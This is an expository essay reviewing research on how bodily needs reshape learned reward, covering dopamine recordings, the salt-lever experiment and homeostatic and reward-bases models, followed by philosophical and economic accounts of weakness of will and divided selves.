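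Nearly all of this work is in mice, and mouse strains differ. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one strain became much more sociable after isolation and preferred the cloth tunnel, another became moderately more sociable and showed no preference for cloth, and two others responded only weakly to isolation. Bacharach and colleagues cite evidence that fasting also strengthens the brain's responses to food in people, but this doesn't show that people have the same circuits.

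### Do separate drives share one reward system?

Different neurons detect hunger, thirst and loneliness, but they may all drive learning through the same dopamine neurons. Reunion neurons connect densely to the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region that supplies the nucleus accumbens with dopamine, and Liu and colleagues recorded dopamine release in the accumbens when mice were reunited. Bacharach and colleagues found that hunger increases the accumbens's response to food.

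*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) tested whether the same dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and water by recording single neurons while mice heard tones that signaled one or the other. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 neurons responded to both tones, as did 62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. Hunger increased the response to the food tone and thirst the response to the water tone, but mostly in the same neurons. A downstream region that received only these signals could learn how good a tone was for the mouse at that moment, but would have difficulty learning which need the reward would satisfy.

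If the same dopamine neurons respond to food and to other rewards, it is unclear how hunger can change only the response to food. Bacharach and colleagues found that after stimulation of AgRP neurons, dopamine neurons received inhibitory signals only about half as often. That should make them respond more strongly to everything, but the response to cocaine fell, and in the experiment with tones, artificial hunger did not change the response to the water tone. Hunger might act on a subset of dopamine neurons that respond to food, or it might strengthen signals about food before they reach the dopamine neurons. The large overlap between the neurons that respond to the two tones favours the second explanation.

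How much food and water share dopamine neurons also seems to depend on what the neurons respond to. Food and water share most of their dopamine neurons for cues such as tones, but much of the teaching signal for the slower effects of eating and drinking is separate. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that after thirsty mice drink, some dopamine neurons track the recovery of their body water over tens of minutes, while different neurons respond to nutrients in the gut. When the researchers separated the taste of a fluid from its later effect on the body, mice quickly learned to prefer the fluid that rehydrated them. Silencing the dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk prevented this learning.

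Hunger also affects dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, found that hunger reduces dopamine signals there, which changes how mice explore a new object. It would be odd for hunger to act on one part of the striatum in this way if the whole striatum received a single reward total. The comparison with the accumbens is loose, though, because the larger dopamine responses there were to food, and the accumbens response to an unfamiliar object may also fall when AgRP neurons are active.

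## Learning experiments on how needs change the value of learned goals

Hunger strengthens a mouse's dopamine response to food it already knows. It is harder to explain how a need an animal has never had before could make it seek out something it has only ever found disgusting. If animals can do this, their past rewards cannot fully explain what they want.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats. They implanted tubes that squirted liquid into the rats' mouths, because rats usually won't choose to drink very salty water. A metal lever slid out of the cage wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the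 levers had no effect.

The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they brought out the levers again without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Most of them also licked their lips or paws while the lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good.

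The rats tasted the salt water again only after that, and now they liked it. Five days later, after they had restored their salt levels, the lever stopped attracting them and became somewhat repellent again, even though they had not tasted the very salty water since the test.

The effect also occurs with tastes. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, salt-deprived rats drink bitter or sour liquids that experimenters once mixed with salt, even when the liquids no longer contain any.

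### Why one stored value cannot explain it

Suppose a rat stores a single value for the salt lever, learned from past rewards, and that value is −4. The injections change the rat's body but not this value, so the lever should still repel it. Seeing the lever without any liquid would only move the value toward zero. The rat expects −4 and gets 0, an error of +4. If it corrects half of each error, the value goes to −2, then −1, then −0.5. The value would rise above zero only if the rat tasted the salt and liked it.

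Storing a different value for each bodily state, as Keramati and Gutkin's learner does, would not help, because these rats had never been short of salt and had no value stored for that state.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes points out that the rats could have learned from their ordinary food that salt is good when they need it, and applied that rule to the lever. They may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of that food was probably a little salty. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but considers it worth checking.

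Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from the earlier model of incentive salience, which is the power of a cue to attract an animal:

attraction = (learned reward + log κ) + γ × value of what comes next

Here γ discounts the future, and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever keeps its learned value. If the learned reward is −4 and log κ rises to 6, the attraction rises to 2 (ignoring what comes next). Multiplying −4 by a positive number could not do this, because the result would still be negative.

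The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why κ applies only to some cues. If it applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too, but it did not. The brain must therefore store what the salt lever predicts as well as how bad that outcome was. Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats needed a memory of the salty taste itself.

### Planning with a model of outcomes

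An animal that plans uses a model of which events follow which. For example, when the lever leads a rat to expect a salty taste, the rat works out how good that taste would be. AI researchers call this model-based learning. Model-free learning stores only values, without recording what they refer to.

Planning alone does not explain the result either, as Dayan and Berridge (2014) recognise in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. They compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures, with an outcome and its value at each leaf. The rats had only nasty memories of intense salt, so no leaf included a pleasant salty taste. A rat that relied on past experience would have predicted something disgusting and stayed away.

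Dayan and Berridge therefore propose that the rat remembers what the lever predicts and re-evaluates it based on its current state. Unlike ordinary planning, this doesn't require the rat to have enjoyed the outcome before, though it does require some innate way to judge an expected taste.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

The homeostatic theory of Keramati and Gutkin, in which reward is a drop in the body's distance from its set points, offers one such way. If h is the current level of something the body regulates and h* is its set point, the distance is

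D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers everything the body regulates, and n and m control how quickly distance grows with need. If an outcome changes the body's state from H to H + K, its reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 2, m is 1, and the squirt adds 4 units of salt. A rat with exactly the right amount of salt moves from a distance of 0 to a distance of 16, so its reward is −16. A rat that is 4 units short moves from 16 to 0, so its reward is +16. A rat that is 2 units short ends up 2 units over, which leaves its distance unchanged, so its reward is zero. The theory explains why the same water can be disgusting, neutral or delicious. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* reports that, with this kind of reward, simulated animals approach or avoid salt depending on its concentration.

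But this is the reward for drinking the salt water, and the rats approached the lever before they drank. A learner that has stored −16 for the lever will still avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that plans. It learns what an action will deliver and estimates the reward from how much that would reduce the present distance. With 4 units of salt predicted and a shortage of 4, the lever is worth +16 the first time the rat sees it in the new state.

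This version has to estimate what a food will do to the body before the body has absorbed it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell, and cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and added a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key began to peck it, but animals that got the same amount directly into the stomach did not, even though water reduced thirst by either route. Taste and smell can't explain all learning, though, given the mice that learned to prefer a fluid because it rehydrated them.

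### Separate values, weighted by need

The reward-bases model of Millidge and colleagues, which keeps a value for each kind of reward and weights it by present need, can also explain the salt experiment, without any planning. For kind i, the prediction error is

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

where rᵢ is the reward of that kind and Vᵢ is its stored value. The animal adds a fraction of this error to Vᵢ(now). If mᵢ is the current need for that kind of reward, the overall value is

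V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

Suppose lever A has a food value of 2 and lever B has a water value of 3. If the weights are 1 for food and 0.2 for water, A is worth 1 × 2 = 2 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the weights are reversed, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 3. The animal prefers B whenever the weight for water is more than two-thirds of the weight for food.

The salt lever works the same way if the weight can be negative. Millidge and colleagues suggest setting the weight to the difference between the set point and the current level. If the lever has a stored salt value of 4, a rat with slightly too much salt might give salt a weight of −1, so the lever is worth −4. After the injections the weight might be +1, so the lever is worth +4. The weight for sugar and the rat's behaviour towards the sugar lever do not change. The need signal would come from hardwired circuits such as those in the hypothalamus.

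This rule has trouble explaining the rats' original disgust, because the weight would be zero for a rat with exactly the right amount of salt, and the rat should not care about the lever. Keramati and Gutkin's formula explains the disgust better, since a large dose of salt moves such a rat away from its set point.

The reward-bases model, which keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, needs less memory than the successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow each other situation and multiplies those figures by the current rewards. In a room of 36 squares, the successor representation needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while a reward-bases model with three kinds of reward needs 36 × 3 = 108. In simulations, the two methods performed about equally well when the valuable object kept changing. The successor representation can cope with any change in what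 is rewarding, but the reward-bases model can only reweight kinds of reward that it already tracks, so a rat with no separate value for salt could not suddenly start to want it.

### When stored values go out of date

The reward-bases formula holds only if the animal's way of behaving, which AI researchers call its policy, stays fixed, as Beren Millidge states in his blog post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. The total future reward is a sum over everything that will happen to the animal, and the animal can split this sum into food and water parts only if the same things will happen in both cases. But when needs change, behaviour usually changes too.

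Suppose a corridor leads to a fork with food worth 4 on the left and water worth 4 on the right. A rat that is always hungry when it goes there turns left every time, so it learns that the corridor has a food value of 4 and a water value of 0. Then it becomes thirsty. At the fork it would turn right, because the stored values there are correct. But if it has to choose between the corridor and a puddle worth 1, it goes to the puddle, because the corridor's water value is still 0. If it enters the corridor while thirsty and turns right, the corridor's water value rises and its food value falls, so it will undervalue the corridor the next time it is hungry.

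Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, found this kind of interference in simulations with two juices whose priority kept switching. The learned value of one juice became corrupted while the simulated animal pursued the other. The usual remedy is to learn each value as if the animal will always choose what is best for that kind of reward, but this leads to the same mistake as with the melon and the fork. In one example, two paths are worth 3.5 and 4.5 to an animal that cares equally about both juices. Adding the separately learned values gives 5 for each path, so the animal picks between them at random.

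They propose that dopamine instead trains the animal to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. With a penalty of strength τ, the animal combines its values with

V = τ × log(w₁e^(V₁/τ) + w₂e^(V₂/τ))

where w₁ and w₂ are its current priorities. If both priorities are 0.5, τ is 1 and the values are 5 and 2, the result is about 4.36, compared with 3.5 for a weighted average, so the larger value counts for more. Mahajan and Seymour prove that the animal will then behave optimally, but only if the reward it is trying to maximise combines the two juices by the same formula. The proof does not cover an animal whose needs simply add up, although their method also did better than ordinary separate learners in that case.

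In the simulations, the values stayed accurate as priorities switched. Testing this in animals would require tasks with at least two steps, because the interference comes from what the animal does later. The salt lever experiment can't test it, because the salt arrived regardless of what the rats did.

### Do dopamine neurons carry separate errors?

Learning separate values requires separate prediction errors, and the monkey recordings that Millidge and colleagues reanalysed give some evidence for them. Lak and colleagues, who made the recordings, had shown the monkey five pictures that predicted three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana. The monkey's choices showed that it liked the largest amount of juice best and the larger amount of banana second best. If dopamine neurons all signalled one overall error, a neuron that responded strongly to one of these two pictures should have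 responded strongly to the other. Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was close to zero and slightly negative. Two neurons fired substantially less than usual after the picture for the larger amount of banana, despite its high ranking.

The model can work without fully specialised neurons. In a simulated network, Millidge and colleagues gave each dopamine neuron a random mixture of food and juice errors, and the network still learned the correct values. The mixtures must differ between neurons so that the pattern of responses shows which reward arrived. For example, one neuron might respond 0.8 to food and 0.2 to juice, while another responds 0.3 to food and 0.7 to juice.

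The more recent mouse recordings, in which tones for food and water mostly excited the same neurons, are therefore a problem for the model. The mouse study recorded far more neurons than the monkey study, so its results should carry more weight, at least for cues. The differences between mouse neurons might still be large enough to distinguish the two rewards, but nobody has shown this.

Other recordings support the weighting by need, though not the separate storage. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues reanalysed, rats learned that one lever gave food and another gave sugar. The experimenters then let them eat their fill of one reward. The first time a lever came out afterwards, the rats released less dopamine if it was the lever for that reward. They had not received the reward from the lever since eating their fill, so a single stored value for the lever could not have changed.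 But an animal that plans could produce the same result without storing separate values.

Dopamine may not be essential for wanting salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' responses to salt depend on the animal's salt balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. This experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, but responses to a learned cue might depend more on dopamine.

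### Do the rats imagine the salt?

A commenter on Millidge's post argued that the rats in the salt experiment were probably imagining a specific outcome and how it would feel. Millidge replied that the result fits this kind of planning and simpler learning that can adapt to changing rewards equally well. He thinks the simpler explanation is more likely because approaching salt is such a basic response that circuits below the cortex could control it.

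He gives two more general arguments. Needs change all day, so if only planning could keep up with them, the simpler system would constantly push for out-of-date actions, and evolution would probably not have kept a system that uses so many resources. Insects also adjust their behaviour to their needs, and they have no cortex to plan with. These arguments make it plausible that brains have a simple way of weighting values by need, but they do not show that the rats used it. The scientific paper by Millidge and colleagues is more cautious than the post and says that mammals may use both.

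Robinson and Berridge's measurements of brain activity do not settle the matter. In rats that saw the lever while short of salt, a marker of recent neural activity rose most in the nucleus accumbens, by up to 1,700%, but also rose more than fivefold in part of the prefrontal cortex.

Both explanations have trouble with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes discusses. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, however, strongly preferred the lever. A rat that could imagine the sugar water, or that had a separate water value for the lever, should not have needed this experience.

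Byrnes explains the difference using his thought assessors. In the salt experiment, an assessor predicts salt whether or not the rat needs it, and the hypothalamus or brainstem responds to that prediction with a positive valence when the body is short of salt. The rat doesn't need to plan, but its prediction must reach these hardwired circuits. He suggests that most such predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it went back in. By contrast, the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap to get sugar water.

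How rats used the flap gives some support for this. In an earlier study by Balleine, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but mostly did not open the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry but often opened the flap. A change in hunger affected flap opening immediately, but affected lever pressing only after more experience.

Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes originally took this to show that the brain predicts nausea only a short way ahead. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because after gagging, even the distant idea of watermelon would make Dickinson's stomach churn.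 So at least in people, the brain can make some of these predictions further ahead than the theory first allowed.

The experiments differed in reward as well as delay, since one used salt and the other sugar water. Other researchers found that thirsty rats worked for sugar water without extra experience if it was dilute, perhaps because it tasted like the ordinary water they had always drunk when thirsty. But in another experiment with salt, by Dickinson and a colleague, rats that needed salt still did not favor the action that had produced it. During training, the rats lived in a cage with one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself; for others it was the reverse. When the experimenters made them short of salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often,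 though rats that had met more salt water in the cage pressed more.

If the rats were planning, or had stored a separate salt value for pressing the lever, they should have pressed more when the lever used to bring salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this made any action they considered seem like a good idea. A more direct test would be to repeat the original experiment with a few seconds of distraction between the salt lever and the salt. The sudden attraction should mostly disappear if Byrnes is right, but such a short delay should make little difference if the rats store a salt value with ordinary discounting.

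### Separate storage, one choice

On any of these explanations, the rat must store what the lever predicts separately from how much it currently needs salt. The lever repelled the rats, then attracted them, then repelled them again, though its history stayed almost the same. Need can turn each stored prediction into a score on the same scale, so separate storage does not give the rat separate goals that it must reconcile. Robinson and Berridge measured the rats' reactions to each lever but did not make them choose between levers, so the evidence for a common scale comes from the model and from other experiments.

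In his post, Millidge hopes engineers could control an AI by adjusting the weights on its goals, which would blend the behaviours it has learned for each. A commenter objected that a driver at a junction who has reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right should not steer between the two. Another answered that the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, let one plan through and suppress those that narrowly lost. The brain can add up the scores for each turn, but it then has to make only one of the turns.

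The salt experiment also counts against the idea that learned motivations are always context-bound, because the rats approached the lever in a state in which they had never been rewarded for doing so. The thirsty rats at the sugar-water lever are better evidence for context-bound motivation, since the lever's value still reflected the hunger in which they had learned it. Practice can strengthen this effect. Byrnes cites a 1982 study by Adams in which rats that had pressed a lever many times kept pressing it after the food it gave had lost its value. His explanation is that pressing the lever had come to seem good in itself, so the rats no longer had to think about the food. A change in need can't correct such an action until the animal thinks about what the action is for, or tries it and is disappointed.

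## Weakness of will and models of the divided self

The rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer valued may not have noticed anything wrong, but people can notice and carry on anyway. Someone can light a cigarette while sincerely believing that it would be better, on the whole, not to. Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. Akrasia seems to show that a person has more than one source of motivation, and so perhaps more than one innate signal.

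The definition leaves out a lot of ordinary conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he knows the cereal is healthier. He is weak-willed only if he thinks the cereal is the better dessert overall, counting pleasure as well as health, and eats the mousse anyway. He doesn't have to lose control of himself to do it, as in the philosopher J. L. Austin's imagined example of calmly taking two segments of ice cream at a dinner where there was one for each guest.

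### Plato's thirsty man

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man can be thirsty and yet unwilling to drink. His companion says this happens constantly, and Socrates concludes that one thing in the man's soul tells him to drink and another forbids it. According to Brown's *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, the argument relies on the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in the same relation. An archer seems to push and pull a bow at once, but one hand pushes while the other pulls. Likewise, if a man both wants and refuses the same drink, one part of him must want it and another refuse it. For Plato, the part that forbids drinking is reason, and the part that wants the drink is appetite.

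Plato finds a third part of the soul, spirit, in the story of Leontius, which Roelofs retells in *You are both one self and many selves*. Leontius comes across a pile of corpses and wants to look, but the wish disgusts him. Eventually he gives in and looks, screaming angrily at his own eyes.

Plato had earlier assigned desires such as hunger and thirst to the body and reasoning to the soul. The same encyclopedia's *Ancient Theories of Soul* points out a problem with this division. When hunger interrupts Socrates' mathematics, the thing that was doing the mathematics seems to be the same thing that now wants lunch. Making appetite a part of the soul deals with the problem, and Brown stresses that for Plato the soul is still one thing as well as many.

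Plato's argument shows that at least two things influence the thirsty man's choice, but not that two parts of him each make choices. Suppose he suspects that the water is bad. Thirst gives drinking a score of +7 and fear of illness gives it −10, so the total is −3 and he doesn't drink. He wants the water in one respect and rejects it in another, which Plato's principle allows, and a single sum decides what he does. Plato's parts also don't match individual drives, since hunger and thirst both belong to appetite but depend on different neurons.

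Roelofs makes a similar point about selves. A self could be a persona that emerges from mental processes, such as a personality or a set of commitments, or it could be the substrate that makes those processes possible. Inner conflict is much better evidence for several personas than for several substrates. Personas are closer to learned motivations than to innate drives, because they take experience to form.

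### Davidson's question

The thirsty man does what he thinks best, so he is not weak-willed. Philosophers have disputed whether anyone ever is since Socrates, who held in another of Plato's dialogues that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will continue on their present one. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a version of this in 1952. He argued that accepting that I ought to get up means accepting an instruction to myself to get up, and that I have not sincerely accepted an instruction if I can follow it and don't. This leaves him two explanations of people who seem weak-willed, neither of which fits Austin and his ice cream. They are either unable to do otherwise, like Medea in the grip of her passions, or are only reporting what other people think they ought to do.

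Judging an action best still has a special connection with doing it. In Hare's comparison, someone judges one stone the roundest in the area and picks up another, which nobody finds puzzling. If judgements about what is best were like that, it would be hard to see why people work out what is best before they act.

In a 1970 paper, Donald Davidson looked for a position in between, asking how weakness of will is possible. He began with two principles that most people would accept. The first is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another, believes they are free to do either, and intentionally does one of them, they will do the one they want more. The second is that if someone judges one thing to be better than another, they want to do it more. Together these imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge to be worse when they believe they are free to do the better thing.

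Davidson was certain that people do act against their better judgement, and he explained how by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. A smoker can judge that, all things considered, not smoking is better, meaning that it is better in relation to all the reasons she has thought about. This differs from the flat judgement that not smoking is better. She can make the first judgement without the second, and light up because she has flatly judged that smoking is better. A juror who agrees that all the evidence points to guilt but still believes the defendant is innocent is in much the same position. Both are irrational, though neither holds contradictory beliefs.

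Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers reject the idea that the smoker must have made a flat judgement in favour of smoking. Some think she can light up while flatly judging that she shouldn't. If so, at least one of Davidson's principles is false, and that may well be the case. Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* calls a combined version of them a folk psychological theory, meaning part of our everyday understanding of other people. The score a brain gives a plan may not match the verdict the person would put into words. In Byrnes's theory, the thought "I'd be better off not smoking" and the thought of reaching for the packet each have their own valence. A person could have both thoughts within a second or two and act on the one with the higher valence.

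### Planners, doers and short-run selves

Economists came to the subject because people pay to restrict their own choices, which makes little sense if they always do what they want. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) modelled a person as an organisation with one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for a moment and cares only about consumption in that moment. Like a firm's owner whose managers have their own interests, the planner can change the doers' incentives, for example by making overspending feel shameful, or take the decision away from them by putting money into a pension they can't touch. This would explain why people joined Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and locked the money away until December.

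Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) modeled a patient long-run self that can change what each short-run self wants, but only by giving up some of its own payoff. Suppose that eating a cake tonight is worth 10, skipping it is worth 12 in later health, and restraint subtracts half the pleasure forgone, which is 5. Skipping is then worth 12 − 5 = 7, so the long-run self lets the short-run self eat. With no cake in the house, the person needs no restraint and gets the full 12 instead of 10. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 to keep cake out of the house, which is why someone might shop only after lunch. Fudenberg and Levine also used the model to explain experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while they were trying to remember something, as if a busy mind increased the loss from restraint.

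Both models divide the person by how far ahead each self looks. No self represents a drive such as hunger, fear or loneliness, unlike the separate learners in the simulated agents of Dulberg and colleagues. Fudenberg and Levine showed that their two selves behave exactly like one decision-maker who finds self-control burdensome, so a researcher who observed only the choices could not tell whether the division was real.

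### How one rule can reverse a preference

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person into successive selves, who have the same tastes but make their choices on different days. They disagree because of the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. Ainslie's curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For example:

value = amount / (1 + 0.25 × days)

Suppose someone who follows this rule can have 50 now or 100 in eight days. The 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 100 / 3 = 33.3, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the 50 was ten days away and worth 50 / 3.5 = 14.3, while the 100 was eighteen days away and worth 100 / 5.5 = 18.2, so she preferred to wait. Her preference reverses four days before the 50 is available, when both are worth 25.

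She has one rule and one kind of reward, and these are enough to make her promise to wait for the 100 and then take the 50, without any separate drives. A friend who saw this might think that she had a prudent self and an impulsive one, but the reversal comes from the shape of her discount curve. If she instead multiplied a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, she would prefer the 50 today, by 50 to 43.0, and would also have preferred it ten days earlier, by 17.4 to 15.0, because both values would have shrunk by the same proportion.

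With the hyperbolic rule, her earlier self has a reason to lock the 50 away, like Thaler and Shefrin's planner. Ainslie is more interested in what she can do without a lock. Her selves are like people who have to bargain with one another, and each choice is evidence of how the later ones will go. Suppose the same choice comes up every ten days, and she believes that if she takes the 50 today she will take it every time. She then has to compare taking the 50 every time with waiting for the 100 every time. Over five choices, the 50s are worth 83.0 in total after discounting and the 100s are worth 81.2, so she takes the 50. Over six, the 50s are worth 86.8 and the 100s 87.7, so she waits.

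This is Ainslie's explanation of personal rules, and of why one lapse can wreck a diet. It also explains why people are so good at finding exceptions. If today is her birthday, she can take the 50 without treating it as evidence about what she will do on other days, so she is again comparing 50 with 33.3.

But the reversal isn't akrasia in Davidson's sense, because when the 50 is in front of her she values it more, so at that moment she is doing what she thinks best. Richard Holton uses "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too easily and keeps "akrasia" for acting against one's present judgement. Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that other philosophers have doubted whether ordinary people use "weakness of will" this way, and that Holton became less sure of it too. The distinction is still useful, because hyperbolic discounting explains broken resolutions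 but doesn't by itself explain why someone would take the money while thinking "this is a mistake". Perhaps what she says to herself still reflects her view from ten days earlier.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, describes another cause of temporary preferences, a burst of appetite that makes something more rewarding for a while. A drug or strong emotion can set off the burst, and people seem not to fully account for their future appetite when they plan. He thinks addiction, as a case of proxy failure, differs from the ordinary pursuit of goals only in the time course of the preference. On this view, a liking for drink that never reversed would be a normal goal, except that it would eventually reduce evolutionary fitness. Reversals caused by appetite are more relevant to innate drives than reversals caused by delay, because hunger or craving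 has to change before the preference does.

### One valuation system or two

Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) concluded that the brain has two systems for valuing rewards, one for immediate rewards and a more patient one for rewards at any delay. They scanned students who were choosing between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Regions including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the certificates was available the same day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded regardless of the delay, and when these were relatively more active, students tended to choose the larger, later certificate.

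A simpler explanation is that a region that tracks value would be more active whenever an immediate reward was on offer, because on Ainslie's curve that reward is worth more than the same reward later. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested this by scanning people who chose between $20 now and larger sums after various delays. They estimated each person's discount curve from the choices and compared it with the brain activity. In the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, activity followed the person's own curve, whether the person was patient or impatient. If these regions had belonged to an impulsive system, their activity should have dropped more steeply with delay than the person's choices did.

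I find this a convincing case against the two systems that McClure and colleagues proposed, but Kable and Glimcher's next study also gave evidence against the simple formula.

In 2010 they reported that people did not reliably reverse their preferences when both rewards moved further into the future. Many seemed to discount from the time of the soonest reward on offer, however far away it was. The example with 50 and 100 therefore shows that one valuation rule can produce a broken resolution, but not that every broken resolution happens this way.

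On the value-based account of self-control, which Elliot Berkman and colleagues set out in 2017, resisting temptation is an ordinary choice in which long-term considerations get enough weight. Suppose a doughnut scores 8 for taste and −6 for health. If health has a weight of 0.5, the total is 8 − 3 = 5 and a dieter eats it. If the weight is 1.5, the total is 8 − 9 = −1 and she doesn't. Todd Hare and colleagues (2009) found something like this in dieters who chose foods in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the food in all of them, but it reflected both taste and health in the dieters who controlled themselves and only taste in the others. A second prefrontal area was more active during successful self-control and seemed to adjust the first one's valuation. The two regions have different roles, but that doesn't imply that they have competing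 motivations.

*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* draws on computational models and neuroscience to argue that no one can overcome their strongest desire at the moment they have it. If that is right, by the time a dieter refuses a doughnut, her desire to eat it is no longer her strongest.

Newer evidence suggests that the brain uses a common scale for only part of the process of choosing. *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain* (Fransen, 2026) combined brain scans with recordings from single neurons in people. Visual areas represented an option's features in the same way whatever the person's goal. Parts of the prefrontal cortex turned those features into values that depended on the goal, and a region further up the midline combined them into one overall value. Before a choice, neurons in several frontal areas tracked the values of the available options, whether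 these were pictures or actions. The areas specialised when tracking the value of the chosen option, with the anterior cingulate cortex tracking it for actions and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for pictures.

Single-neuron recordings matter here because a brain scanner averages over many neurons. If some neurons in a region encoded the value of food and others nearby encoded the value of company, the region could appear to use one common scale. But Fransen's features are not innate drives, and the brain could use a shared scale for decisions whether it learns from one teaching signal or hundreds.

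### Wants that people disown

People describe some of their wants as their own and others as intrusions, which is odd if one score decides what they do. A smoker who is trying to quit says that he wants to stop but has an urge to smoke. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains the difference by proposing that the human reward function includes what he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when someone they are attending to is attending to them and seems pleased, or when they merely imagine that person's approval. In his view, the wants that people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols, while most of the rest of the reward function, such as the reward for eating when hungry, produces urges. Both kinds of want would therefore come from hardwired circuits.

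*Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, last revised in July 2026, considers someone who wants to get out of bed but can't leave a soft pillow. The thought of the pillow and the thought of himself getting up both have positive valence. Each can set off planning towards its own goal, and his mind can flip between them. He sees getting up as what he wants because that thought is about himself, and he experiences the pillow as an outside force.

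The desire to quit has an advantage over the desire to smoke, because elaborate plans usually involve managing one's own mind, which means thinking about oneself. The smoker could drive to a friend's house so that the smell of smoke would break his resolve. But to make that plan he has to picture himself giving in, which is unpleasant, so he tends to drop it. Simple plans can avoid this self-reflection. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes describes someone who empties his father's bag, takes the cigarette from the bottom and puts everything back, without thinking of himself as a person who is smoking again.

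On this account, willpower means holding the thought of oneself getting up so firmly in mind that thoughts of the pillow can't intrude. This often fails, and Byrnes suggests that people have an innate drive against deliberately controlling their attention, because a mind fixed on one thing misses useful stray thoughts. As far as he knows, nobody has looked for the brainstem signal this would require. If the signal exists, it could be the cost of restraint in Fudenberg and Levine's model, and it would help explain why people find temptation harder to resist when their memory is busy.

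Byrnes also doubts that people who save up for something are giving up present pleasure for the future. Someone saving for a car feels proud of saving today and probably tells their friends about it. If he is right, much of the behavior that seems to come from Thaler and Shefrin's far-sighted planner is driven by another immediate reward.

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that conflicts between what people want and what they want to want almost always involve pride or shame in how others see them. Part of this has independent support. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) reviews evidence that pride, shame and guilt evolved to manage how much other people value us. A news report by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara quotes Sznycer calling pride "an internal reward" for acts that others value. He and Byrnes agree about pride,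 although Sznycer's co-authors include Leda Cosmides, whose school of psychology would probably reject Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

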